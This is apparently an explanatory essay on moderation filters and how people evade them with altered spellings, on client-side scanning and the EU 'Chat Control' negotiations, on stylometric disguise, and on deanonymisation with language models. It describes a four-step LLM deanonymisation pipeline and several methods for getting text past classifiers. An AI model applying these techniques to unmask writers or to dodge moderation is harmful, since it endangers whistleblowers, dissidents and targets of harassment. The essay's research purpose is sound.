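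There is good evidence that Facebook removed posts it should have left up. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict and had Arab annotators judge them. More than half should not have been removed, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*. Annotators from another background might have judged some posts differently, and a sample of deleted posts can't show what share of all Arabic posts Facebook wrongly removed.

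A review commissioned by Meta found that the company had deleted Arabic posts about the violence at a far higher rate than Hebrew ones, according to a news report quoted by Werdmuller. The disparity appeared in decisions by both employees and software. Together with the evidence of wrongful removals, it makes bias a likely explanation, though it wouldn't prove bias on its own because the Arabic posts might have contained more violations.

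The complaints continued in the next war. According to Waging Nonviolence (2025), Human Rights Watch documented more than a thousand cases in October and November 2023 in which Facebook or Instagram removed or suppressed peaceful support for Palestinians. These cases show that the problem was widespread, but they don't measure how common it was because they include only those the organisation found.

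It is harder to say whether this was moderation or censorship. Meta wrote the rules, published them and allowed appeals, and it called its removal of footage from an Israeli raid on the al-Aqsa mosque in 2021 "enforcement errors". But Israeli officials had said they worked closely with Facebook to monitor and remove "inflammatory content", according to Hyperallergic's *People Are Using an Ancient Method of Writing Arabic*. When an official reports a post and the company removes it under its own rules, the writer may never learn that a government was involved. Officials may not have been behind most of the removals, though, since a poorly trained Arabic classifier could have caused many of them without any request.

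Undotted Arabic script hid violent messages from Facebook's filter for the same reason that it hid a report on a family's eviction. Some users shared a picture post with the words "Death to Israel" in undotted letters and a taunt aimed at Zuckerberg. The post was still up when Middle East Eye published *Facebook users deploy old Arabic font to bypass algorithm, support Palestinians*.

### One decoder for insults and dissent

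Suppose the owner of the vegetarian forum improves its filter so that it turns "h4m" back into "ham". The owner then bans complaints about the owner, and a member writes "the 0wner takes br1bes". The improved filter restores those words too, because it replaces digits with letters whatever the subject, so the owner has to change only the list of forbidden topics.

A defence against undotted Arabic would work the same way. An operator could remove the dots from every post and train the classifier on undotted text, so that both spellings became the same input. Some different words would then look identical, causing new mistakes. But the classifier would be more likely to detect the violent slogan, and a government could use the same method to improve its detection of protesters' names.

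The later step, in which a classifier decides whether the restored text breaks a rule, is easier to restrict. Limiting the training data offers some protection when the classifier is small and specialised. A classifier trained only on labelled insults won't recognise most political criticism, so a censor would have to collect new examples and retrain it. The same limits offer very little protection with a large general-purpose language model, because changing what it looks for may take only a new prompt. The leaked instructions put all 38 categories in a prompt, so a censor could add another by typing it in.

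A platform could publish the categories its filter looks for and take no action against a post merely for its unusual spelling, which is the opposite of what China's 2024 campaign did. It could also delete decoded text once any appeal is over, so that nobody can search it later for another purpose. The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that only an independent court should decide whether speech is illegal, and that other officials should not be able to force companies to remove it. Courts can't review millions of posts a day, so platforms would still enforce their own rules on most of them.

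Platforms could also tell writers when a government official has reported their post. Slaieh would then at least have known whether to complain about Facebook's software or a government's request.

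## What does scanning for forbidden text do to users' privacy?

Anyone can already read public posts, but scanning private messages exposes their contents to a system that neither person in the conversation chose to include. If a filter wrongly flags a member's paprika recipe on the vegetarian forum, the member loses a post. When the mistake involves a private message, a stranger at the messaging company may read a family conversation and pass it to the police.

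Some services are hard to place on either side of this line. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, suggest asking whether people use the system as a private space. By that test, an encrypted messenger is private, and a blog is public even if the blogger runs it from a computer at home. Cloud backups and shared drives are in between.

### Reading the message before encryption

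Companies do most of their scanning on their own servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble a message, so the company that carries it has no readable text to classify. Client-side scanning gets around the problem by moving the classifier onto the user's device. For text, it would work roughly like this:

1. The provider chooses a type of classifier, and an organisation that holds examples of the forbidden material trains it.
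2. The provider installs the classifier on every user's phone through an ordinary software update.
3. When someone writes a message, the classifier scores it before the app encrypts it. It can also score incoming messages after the app has decrypted them.
4. If the score is over the threshold, the phone alerts the provider's server, which may run another automated check and then show the material to a person.
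5. If the reviewer agrees with the classifier, the provider may report the user to the police.

Encryption still stops anyone who intercepts a message in transit from reading it, but it does little to protect someone whose phone has already sent a copy to a reviewer. Abelson and colleagues call the practice bulk interception and want the law to treat it like wiretapping. Supporters reply that little or nothing leaves the phone unless the classifier flags something. This does differ from a wiretap that records everything, but how much depends on how often the classifier is wrong and what it is built to detect.

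Users can't easily check what scanning software is looking for, and an update can change what it looks for. In 2009 China required new computers to come with Green Dam, which the authorities advertised as a pornography filter. According to Abelson and colleagues, it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. Its code was so faulty that any website a user visited could take control of the computer.

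### Europe's fight over "Chat Control"

European Union law protects the confidentiality of private communications. Since 2021, a temporary exemption has let messaging and email services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them sexually. Grooming takes place largely in text, so detecting it requires a text classifier.

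In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order services to search for abuse images and grooming, even in encrypted chats, which would have required client-side scanning. The European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages, and after years of argument so did the member states, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, settled on making voluntary scanning permanent, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules*. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament and a leading opponent of the law, called this a "Trojan Horse" for warrantless mass surveillance (Euronews, 2025).

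The temporary exemption was due to end on April 3, 2026. On March 11, the Parliament voted 458 to 103 to extend it to August 2027, with much tighter limits. Under those limits, services could have looked for known abuse material, but for grooming only after a concrete report. Any tool that scanned text would have had to detect suspicious patterns without working out the substance of the message, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026).

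The Council and the Parliament could not agree on these limits. On March 26 the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption lapsed. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, was gravely concerned about investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

The gap lasted less than four months. In July, 314 members of the Parliament voted to reject the Council's version and 276 voted against rejecting it. But rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 360, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). Members did amend the regulation to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council accepted that change and adopted the regulation on July 23. It allows voluntary scanning, including for grooming, until April 3, 2028, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends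 interim rules for voluntary detection*.

The permanent law is still unsettled. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises the positions reported in a leaked German diplomatic cable of November 18. At least nine governments want services to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, while others would accept scanning only for images. France and Hungary told the other governments that they would not give up scanning for grooming. The Parliament wants searches limited to known material and specific users, with prior approval.

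Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, which had seemed to be the only settled point. But a document leaked on December 1 shows that Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed removing their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), the German Bar Association believes this could lead to client-side scanning. The proposal would not force companies to scan encrypted chats, but it could allow them to. The negotiators are due to meet again on December 8, and if they fail to agree, the interim rules stay in force until 2028.

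### How well can software recognise grooming?

Supporters of scanning argue that children who are being abused often can't report it, and that a company may be the only outsider able to notice. The Commission says reports of online grooming rose twelvefold in three years, though this may reflect better detection as well as more abuse. It also says companies' voluntary reports help the police identify victims. A coalition of child-rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that collects reports of abuse images, describes the technology for matching known images as effective, already in use and protective of privacy.

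That defence doesn't apply to text. A program can compare the digital fingerprint of a picture with those of pictures that experts have already judged illegal. It makes some mistakes, but its task is narrow. There is no equivalent list of grooming messages. "Don't tell your mum we talked" could come from an abuser or from a grandfather planning a birthday party, so the classifier has to infer the relationship and the intention behind the words.

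By December 1, 594 researchers had signed a letter asking the EU to reject indiscriminate scanning, partly because they consider the detection of images and grooming unreliable. They warned that an error rate of a few percent would expose millions of innocent people's messages to review, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026).

Published error rates for detecting grooming in text are scarce. In 2022 the Commission cited a Microsoft figure of 88% for one grooming detector, meaning human reviewers would confirm 88 of every 100 conversations it flagged and dismiss the other 12. The best program in PAN, a 2012 research competition, found nearly 80% of the predators in a collection of online chats, and 98% of the people it flagged were predators. But adult volunteers posed as the children in those chats, and the innocent chats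 came from other websites, so the program may partly have learned to tell the websites apart.

Neither figure gives the share of innocent conversations that a detector flags in everyday use, which is the rate that matters most for privacy. Suppose a service carries 100 million conversations, 10,000 of which involve grooming. A classifier that catches 80% of the grooming and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest will flag 8,000 grooming conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about 7% of its flags will be correct. To reach Microsoft's 88%, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent conversation in 92,000.

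Having a person check each flagged conversation intrudes on users' privacy, though supporters can fairly reply that the check keeps a flag from going straight to the police. Many of the 100,000 conversations would be between teenagers in a relationship or between parents and children, which people would least like a stranger to read. Raising the threshold for flagging would spare most of these conversations, but Abelson and colleagues expect that a threshold high enough to keep the workload manageable would miss most of the serious cases.

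A service could also limit scanning to conversations between an adult and a child. It would then have to know every user's age, which for many services means collecting identity documents or estimating ages from photographs. The service would scan fewer private messages but hold more personal data.

### If offenders can evade the scanner, who is left?

Critics argue that scanning mostly affects people with nothing to hide, since determined offenders will get around it. If only some apps scan, motivated groups will switch to others, while most people will stay on the apps their friends use. A scanner on the phone also gives an attacker a copy to study. When Apple proposed client-side scanning for images in 2021, outsiders reverse engineered a version of the matching program that was already on iPhones in about two weeks. With a text classifier, the same access would let an offender test unlimited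 wordings without sending a message.

The argument is strongest for offenders who write to each other. Two people who trust each other can agree on a private code that no classifier has seen. A groomer has less freedom, because the child has not agreed to any code and must still understand the message. In the terms that Fillies and colleagues use, heavy disguise would lose the groomer's only intended reader. But grooming often begins with friendly conversation that needs no disguise, and moderation systems are poor at recognising implied hostility. An abuser can also ask the child to move to a service that doesn't scan.

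Many offenders don't seem to be careful. Abelson and colleagues note that Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases of child abuse material in the United States in one year, years after it began scanning for such material. So scanning does find people who could have avoided it, but the number of reports doesn't show how many of them were dangerous. Abelson and colleagues point out that proper statistics on outcomes are missing, and they ask the authorities to publish how many cases led to investigations, prosecutions and convictions.

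Evasion lowers the ratio of benefit to intrusion. If half the groomers on the invented service learn to evade the classifier completely, it flags 4,000 grooming conversations instead of 8,000, but it still flags about 100,000 innocent ones because innocent people have no reason to disguise their messages. A government that considered the original tradeoff barely acceptable should find the new one hard to defend.

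The Parliament's approach avoids most of this intrusion because it limits searches to suspects and leaves nearly everyone else's messages unread. But it can't discover a groomer whom nobody suspects yet, and a frightened child may never make a report that would raise suspicion. This is the strongest reason for scanning everyone, though it would be more persuasive if someone had shown that text classifiers find many such children.

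Making a scanner harder to evade also makes it more intrusive. The Parliament's March text would have allowed tools that detect patterns in messages but can't deduce their substance. A word list comes close to meeting that condition, but altered spellings such as "h4m" get past it. A language model that can recognise disguised or implied meanings has to interpret the conversation, so lawmakers probably can't get a scanner that is hard to evade and also understands very little of what people write.

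### When a government reads public posts

Public posts also raise privacy problems when a government collects them and connects them to a person's legal status. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That June, the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to set their accounts to public, which opened posts meant for friends to official review.

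A person can lose a degree or a job because of a false positive in such a review. The mistakes that moderation filters make are likely here too. A student who condemns Hamas, or quotes a news report about it, uses many of the same words as a supporter. According to Abelson and colleagues, Europol was looking for drugs and guns in 2021 by searching text for some 5,000 words in several languages, including slang. They expect that running such a list on everyone's phone would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers.

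There is some evidence that people changed what they posted. Three American unions sued over the surveillance in October 2025 and said that members had deleted posts, stopped posting or left social media. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and it is more about people going silent than about coded language. It is hard to establish whether visa holders also began to disguise their words, because those who were most afraid have probably deleted the posts that a researcher would need for comparison. Algospeak also protects visa holders less than it protects a TikTok creator, who mainly needs to get past an automated filter. An official who has singled out an account can read the posts slowly and ask someone what they mean.

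### Why platforms look beyond the text

A writer can change a word in a second, but getting an older account, another internet connection or a different computer takes more effort. A platform that keeps missing altered text therefore has good reason to look more closely at the account and the device.

In 2021, Reddit accidentally revealed how far this can go when Relay, an independent Reddit app, spent about an hour showing a volunteer moderator the site's internal reasons for removing spam. The app usually displays these only as "Auto". The moderator, lyra (2026), published the details in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*. Its example record, for a single comment, includes the following items.

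| Information in the record | Value |
|---|---|
| Text score, labelled "perspective spam" | 0.73 |
| Age of the account | 0.06 days (about 86 minutes) |
| Karma, a tally of other users' votes | −1 |
| Reports | 4 |
| Internet provider | Comcast |
| Email domain | gmail.com |
| Browser | Microsoft Edge on Windows |
| Language setting | US English |
| Connection fingerprint | A code for how the browser sets up an encrypted connection |

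The text score is the only item in the table that depends on what the person wrote. It probably came from Jigsaw's Perspective, which also offered a spam rating. The reason given for the removal was "potential spam content from unproved user", so the account's short history evidently mattered too. The record doesn't show how much weight Reddit gave each item or whether it used them all in the decision, and the system may have changed since 2021.

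In the vegetarian forum example, such information helps catch evaders but also harms innocent newcomers. "Selling smoked h4m" and "Selling smoked paprika" both scored 1.0, so no threshold could separate them. Suppose the owner starts judging the writer as well as the post, and adds 1.5 to the score of any post from an account less than a day old. A ham seller who keeps opening new accounts now scores 2.5, above the threshold of 2, however they spell "ham". But a newcomer selling smoked paprika also scores 2.5, and an established member can still sell h4m.

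People with good reasons for privacy can easily look like spammers to such a filter. Someone who has left a violent partner may open a new account under a new email address, and a dissident may connect through a service that hides their location and that spammers use too. To avoid suspicion, they would have to keep one account for years and connect from home, which would make them easier to trace.

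Services are still tempted to collect this information when messages are encrypted. Abelson and colleagues note that a service that can't read its users' messages still moderates using complaints and metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. It can't hand over the text of a message, but it may be able to say which account sent it, from which connection and on what kind of device. That may be all a government needs to find a critic, however well the critic has disguised the words.

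## Can altered text protect a writer's identity?

Rewriting a text can make its author harder to identify, but changing a letter or two in a sensitive word hardly helps. Suppose the member of the vegetarian forum who wrote "the 0wner takes br1bes" had used a new account and hidden their location. The spelling might get the complaint past the filter, but the owner could still use a classifier to identify the writer by comparing the complaint with everything the members have posted under their usual names.

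### What a text gives away

Authorship attribution means identifying the writer of a text from its style or content. Traditionally, a classifier learns from writing samples by each candidate and picks the candidate whose samples are most like the anonymous text. The best-known case is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays published anonymously in the 1780s to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians disagreed about who wrote 12 of them, and most studies of their style point to James Madison.

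Classifiers that identify writers rely heavily on words that people choose without thinking. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) used 557 measurements, 403 of them the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of", which appear whatever the subject. The rest included punctuation, digits, parts of speech and common letter sequences. Writing "br1bes" instead of "bribes" leaves all the function words unchanged.

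Another method they tested looks at how a writer chooses between synonyms. It compares the anonymous text with each candidate's samples and calculates

match = Σ (n × s),

where n is how often the two texts share a word and s is the number of synonyms that word has. Very common words don't count. If both texts use "verdant" once and it has ten synonyms, it adds 10 to the match. A shared "carrot" with no synonyms adds nothing, because anyone writing about carrots would use it.

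Attribute inference means guessing facts about the writer, such as their sex, age or home town, rather than their name. Earlier programs mostly predicted age and sex from features researchers had selected. A language model can also use local expressions and passing remarks. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

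They tested nine language models on 520 Reddit users' comments. GPT-4 did best, and the table shows how often its first guess was right.

| Attribute | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

"Correct" here means that GPT-4's answer matched what the researchers had written down after reading the person's comments. The researchers were fairly sure of only 1,066 of a possible 4,160 answers, and the test left out the rest. So the table shows that a model can pick up nearly everything a careful human reader would, but not that it can work out most people's income from their posts. The main change is that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers did.

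### Disguising a style by hand

Brennan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could hide their writing style. They recruited 45 writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each supplied at least 6,500 words of formal writing, such as essays or work reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how. In the other, they described their day while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The task took about an hour.

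The researchers trained three attribution methods on people's ordinary writing. When people tried to hide their style, the methods' accuracy fell from as much as 95% to roughly the level of guessing, although the method that used 557 measurements stayed somewhat above it. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, one method attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. Most people had simply used shorter words and sentences.

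*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) suggests that disguise explains only part of the drop in accuracy found in the original study. In that study, the ordinary passages came from the same documents as the training samples and often shared their subjects, while the disguised passages were about a new subject. The 2022 experiment added a control group of 21 people who described their neighbourhood without disguising their style. With ten candidates, a classifier identified writers in the control group 40% of the time and those who hid their style or imitated another 20% of the time. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

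Disguise therefore halved the classifier's accuracy, a useful effect, but much smaller than the original figures suggest. The groups were small, with 27 people hiding their style and 17 imitating McCarthy. The classifier was only 40% accurate on undisguised writing, so moving to a new subject and kind of writing also gives some protection by itself.

### Three tests for a rewriting program

A program that disguises a writer has to hide who wrote the text, preserve its meaning and make it read naturally. Replacing every word at random would hide the author but make the text useless. Stilted text may also hide the author, but readers can tell that someone has tampered with it.

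One approach uses an attribution model to choose which words to replace. It resembles the search for words that lower a toxicity score, but here the score measures how strongly the text points to its author. Kacmarcik and Gamon, in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, developed an early version that shows writers which features to change. Brennan and colleagues report that 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution of the disputed Federalist Papers from Madison to Alexander Hamilton. But Kacmarcik and Gamon changed only the numbers that represented the text, without having to find replacement words that made sense.

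*Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) describes Mutant-X, which generates many altered versions of a text and keeps those that best combine a low chance of attribution with the original meaning. With any such method, the writer doesn't know which attribution model an opponent will use, and changes that fool one model may leave intact the writing habits that another relies on.

Back-translation, in which a program translates the text into another language and back, often failed all three tests in 2012. Brennan and colleagues' synonym method correctly attributed 84.5% of the original passages, 80.5% after translation through German and 84.8% after translation through Japanese. The accuracy of the other two methods fell from about 65% to between 44% and 59%. One sentence began "You are dead" after passing through German and Japanese, where the original began "Just remember that the things you put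 into your head".

Translation software has improved since then. In the 2022 experiment, translating text into Japanese and back reduced attribution roughly as much as imitating McCarthy did, and usually kept the meaning. Misspellings remained a problem. After translation into German and back, "optomistic" was unchanged and "footbal" had become "foot bales". Online translators also receive a copy of the original, so a whistleblower would need software that works offline.

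Rewriting with a language model can change sentence structure as well as words. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) translates the text through a chain of languages, has a language model rewrite it repeatedly in the voices of different imaginary people, and paraphrases it line by line. The translator and the language model run on the writer's own computer.

Rewriting a text with an AI model may hide the writer's style, but the model leaves its own style in the text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as AI-written in 81% of texts for which a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the wording. As more people use AI to polish their writing, signs of AI use reveal less about who the author is. But a journalist who receives a whistleblower's letter in AI prose may think it is fake.

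### Deanonymisation with language models

Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous text or account to a person, or to another account they use. It used to require either tidy data, such as lists of film ratings, or hours of work by a skilled investigator. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had language models do it from ordinary posts, in four steps:

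1. A model summarises each account's posts into a list of identifying details, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. A search program finds the most similar profiles among the candidates.
3. A model compares the best matches in detail and picks one or none.
4. The program estimates how likely the match is to be right, and names nobody if the estimate is too low.

The table shows the results of three experiments that used these steps. The older method adapts one that researchers had used to identify Netflix users from their film ratings. For both methods, the table gives the share of accounts correctly linked when 99% of the links the method proposed were right.

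| Task | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to an account on the forum Hacker News | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts before and after a year's gap | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

The figure is low because the film experiment used only people's opinions of films. Users who had mentioned more of the same films in both places were much easier to match. At 90% precision, the program linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

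In a separate test, a model with web access tried to find the real names of 338 Hacker News users from summaries of their posts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and each profile cost $1 to $4. The users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers had removed the names and links. Because these users weren't trying to be anonymous, they probably revealed more about themselves than a careful dissident would, so a dissident would be harder to identify.

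The researchers also tested the model on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They judged that, of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the model had named nine correctly and two incorrectly.

A program that rarely makes mistakes in such experiments could still accuse many innocent people, because in real life the right person may not be among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues express the share of accusations that are right as

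precision = mr / [mr + mw + (1 − m)f].

Here m is the share of anonymous accounts whose owner is among the candidates. Of those accounts, the program links a share r to the right person and a share w to the wrong one. It also links a share f of the remaining accounts to a candidate, always wrongly. Suppose r is 45%, and w and f are both 0.5%. If every owner is among the candidates, precision, the share of accusations that are right, is 99%. If only one owner in a hundred is among them, precision falls to 47%.

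An attacker can reduce these mistakes by acting only on the strongest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of those matches, with 90% of its identifications correct. That won't identify most users, but it may be enough for someone who wants to expose any critics they can.

### A name from one text

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without a search or a list of candidates. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word samples of her writing, and it named her every time, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). It could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

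Desai and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, giving models 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

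Identification depends heavily on how familiar the model is with the writer. The conference's reviewers were researchers, many of whom presumably had papers online. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by authors it said it did not know, and it named no Reddit account that had not posted in the same community before. So these figures don't show that a model can recognise someone who opens a second account to discuss a subject they have never written about. Lermen and colleagues' approach may still identify that person, because it can search the web for matching details.

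### Why hiding is harder than evading

A post has to get past a filter only once, but a writer who wants to remain anonymous has to avoid revealing their identity in every post, including those they wrote before they had anything to hide.

What a writer says may identify them even if their style is disguised. Lermen and colleagues' method relies mainly on content rather than style. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymising tool that replaced names, places, dates and ages with asterisks. GPT-4 still guessed the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool helped most with details that people had stated outright. For the details that human readers had found hardest to work out, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%. Desai and colleagues call AI paraphrasing a partial defence because clues in the content survive it. To protect the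 commuter in Melbourne, a program would have to delete the hook turn, which was the point of the complaint.

Altering new text doesn't change a writer's old posts, which an opponent can still use for comparison. Deleting those posts doesn't remove what models have already learned from them, or the copies that other people have kept. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper writes that Claude recognised her even from a text she wrote in high school.

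An opponent can also adapt to the disguise. Brennan and colleagues trained their classifiers only on ordinary writing, so their results don't show how well a disguise would work against a classifier trained on disguised text. The 2022 replication cites earlier research showing that one can often tell which languages a back-translated text has passed through. The forum owner could then put every member's old posts through the same languages and compare the results with the complaint. Translation would change all the texts in similar ways, and any remaining differences between writers could still point to the right person. The same method could work against rewriting by a language model if the owner could guess which model the writer used.

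### When the disguise becomes a fingerprint

An unusual spelling can identify the person who uses it. Suppose 5% of a forum's 1,000 members write "recieve", 4% write "whilst" and 10% put two spaces after a full stop. If these habits are unrelated, only one person in 5,000 has all three, so a complaint that contains them probably points to a single member. Some habits go together, which would leave more suspects.

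Altered spellings can narrow the search in the same way. Millions of people write "seggs", so the word does little to identify any one of them. But if only one member of the forum has ever replaced the "i" in a word with a 1, a post containing "br1bes" is probably by that member. A writer who fears both the filter and exposure has to choose between a new spelling, which is more likely to get past the filter, and a common one, which is safer for the writer but more likely to be on the filter's list.

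Choosing substitutes at random, as the program for Sina Weibo did, avoids a consistent personal habit. The altered text may still show that the writer used the program, which matters if few people do. A writer who worries more about being identified than about being filtered would often do better to use plain, correctly spelled words and leave out details that only a few people know.

That advice is hard for a whistleblower to follow, because the details make the complaint worth reading. Brennan and colleagues imagine an employee who anonymously describes abuses at a company with about 100 staff. The employer already has everyone's emails and reports to compare with the letter. If the letter describes a meeting that only five people attended, the employer can probably narrow the suspects to those five without a classifier.

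### The same disguise hides a harasser

Harassers and fraudsters also benefit from these methods. The seller of smoked ham who keeps opening new accounts may write the same way in all of them, which would help the forum link the accounts, but a language model could give each one its own style. Someone who sends threats to a former partner could disguise their writing with the same methods a dissident uses.

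Investigators have identified writers by their style for legitimate purposes. An American wrote the blog "Gay Girl in Damascus" while posing as a Syrian woman. Other evidence exposed the hoax, but Brennan and colleagues report that the blog's style also closely matched the real author's. They quote an FBI report that describes a growing need to identify people from typed text because so much communication is no longer handwritten.

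The police can often get connection records, payment details or the contents of a phone, so a disguised style may deprive them of only one lead among several. A stalker or an employer usually has less access to such records and depends more on the text. This difference is a good reason to let people use anonymising software, even though some will abuse it. But someone who receives anonymous threats may also have only the messages, and may struggle to persuade the police to look for more evidence.

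A harasser can also imitate someone else's writing style to get that person blamed. After reading 2,500 words of McCarthy's novel, amateurs in Brennan and colleagues' study often imitated him well enough that a classifier attributed their writing to him. Courts in Britain and the United States have accepted evidence based on writing style, though one technique that English courts used in the 1990s was later heavily criticized as inaccurate. Brennan and colleagues advise against relying on such evidence when certainty matters, unless there is almost no chance that the writer disguised their style.

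## Should researchers publish attacks and defences that either side can use?

Publishing a better way to disguise text helps both whistleblowers and harassers, and publishing a better way to read disguised text helps both moderators and censors. Supporters of publishing usually argue that openness makes systems more secure. Critics reply that making a system harder to fool is no benefit when the system does harm.

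### The security argument

Supporters of openness argue that abusers will find a classifier's weaknesses whether or not researchers write about them. Defenders can repair only the weaknesses they know about, so publication should help them more. *TaeBench* (2024) collected altered texts from more than 20 attack methods, removed the poor ones and used the rest to train toxicity classifiers. The training made the classifiers better at resisting attacks that were not in the training data. This work would have been much harder if the inventors of those methods had kept them secret.

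In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that AI researchers borrowed this reasoning from software security, where it often holds. Programmers can usually fix a flaw within weeks, and an automatic update then removes it from users' computers. Many misuses of AI have no such fix. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no update can change.

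Text moderation falls somewhere in between. A platform can replace its filter for every user at once, but only if it has a better filter to install.

### When the attacker is a dissident

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, object to treating everyone who attacks a system as a villain. Governments, employers and the police use machine learning to make decisions about large numbers of people, who often can't opt out or vote on its use. Fooling the system may be one of their few ways to resist. But a facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that helps it identify the robber also helps it identify the protester.

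They also describe how an arms race could leave protesters worse off:

1. Protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces.
2. Protesters wear clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the state counters it with a toolkit that researchers have published.
3. Protesters switch to specially printed glasses, and the state starts identifying people by their irises or the way they walk.

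The scenario is invented, but platforms have a similar incentive to examine accounts and devices when they can't rely on the words.

Some attacks also help people investigate a system. One kind can reveal whether a company used someone's photograph to build a face database, which that person might need to know before suing. Another can extract enough of a lender's model to check whether it uses race.

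This argument shows that robustness isn't good in itself, but not that it usually does harm. Most people who try to get past a spam filter are probably spammers. Whether a stronger filter is an improvement depends on what it removes and what happens to the people it catches.

### What researchers say about their own work

In 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their research. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) used these statements to find out what researchers who study attacks and defences value. They searched the titles of 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "robust" and "attack", then read the results and kept 91 relevant papers, 88 of which had a statement.

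| Assumption in the statement | Made it | Didn't make it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems should be robust, whatever their use | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

They conclude that these values stop researchers from seeing that attacks could protect people. The first row supports the claim about robustness fairly well. The second row is weaker support for the claim that most researchers in the field think attackers are bad, because fewer than half of the statements said so. The people who wrote the paper also classified the statements, and 58 of the 88 statements mainly restated the research's conclusions, so those 58 may reveal little about their writers' beliefs.

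The survey also doesn't show that these values are why researchers build few protective tools. They may lack funding, for example. About a third of the 91 papers had military funding, though that doesn't prove the funders influenced the results.

Interest in protective uses has since grown enough for them to have a name, "AdvML4G", short for adversarial machine learning for social good. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) defines it partly by the condition that it must not introduce new kinds of harm to society. That condition is hard to meet with a tool that disguises text, because harassers can use such a tool too.

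### Tools for pushing back

In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) argue for "protective optimization technologies", tools that people can use against a system that harms them. The company that runs the system may not know about the harm, or may profit from it. The people affected know what the system does to them, and they can change the information it receives without the company's cooperation. They may be able to remove the harm, reduce it or shift it elsewhere, or at least expose it.

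One of their examples is a program that rewrites text to stop a company from inferring the writer's personal traits. In another, Uber drivers all switch off the app so that it raises fares. Algospeak works in a similar way, although nobody designed it as a protective technology.

They tested the idea on Leonia, a town in New Jersey where the navigation app Waze sent drivers through residential streets to avoid a busy highway. In their simulation, Waze began rerouting drivers through the town when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles an hour. If the town made some streets up to 75% slower, for example with speed bumps, the rerouting wouldn't begin until highway traffic slowed to 19 miles an hour. But residents' own journeys would take longer, and the traffic would probably move to other towns.

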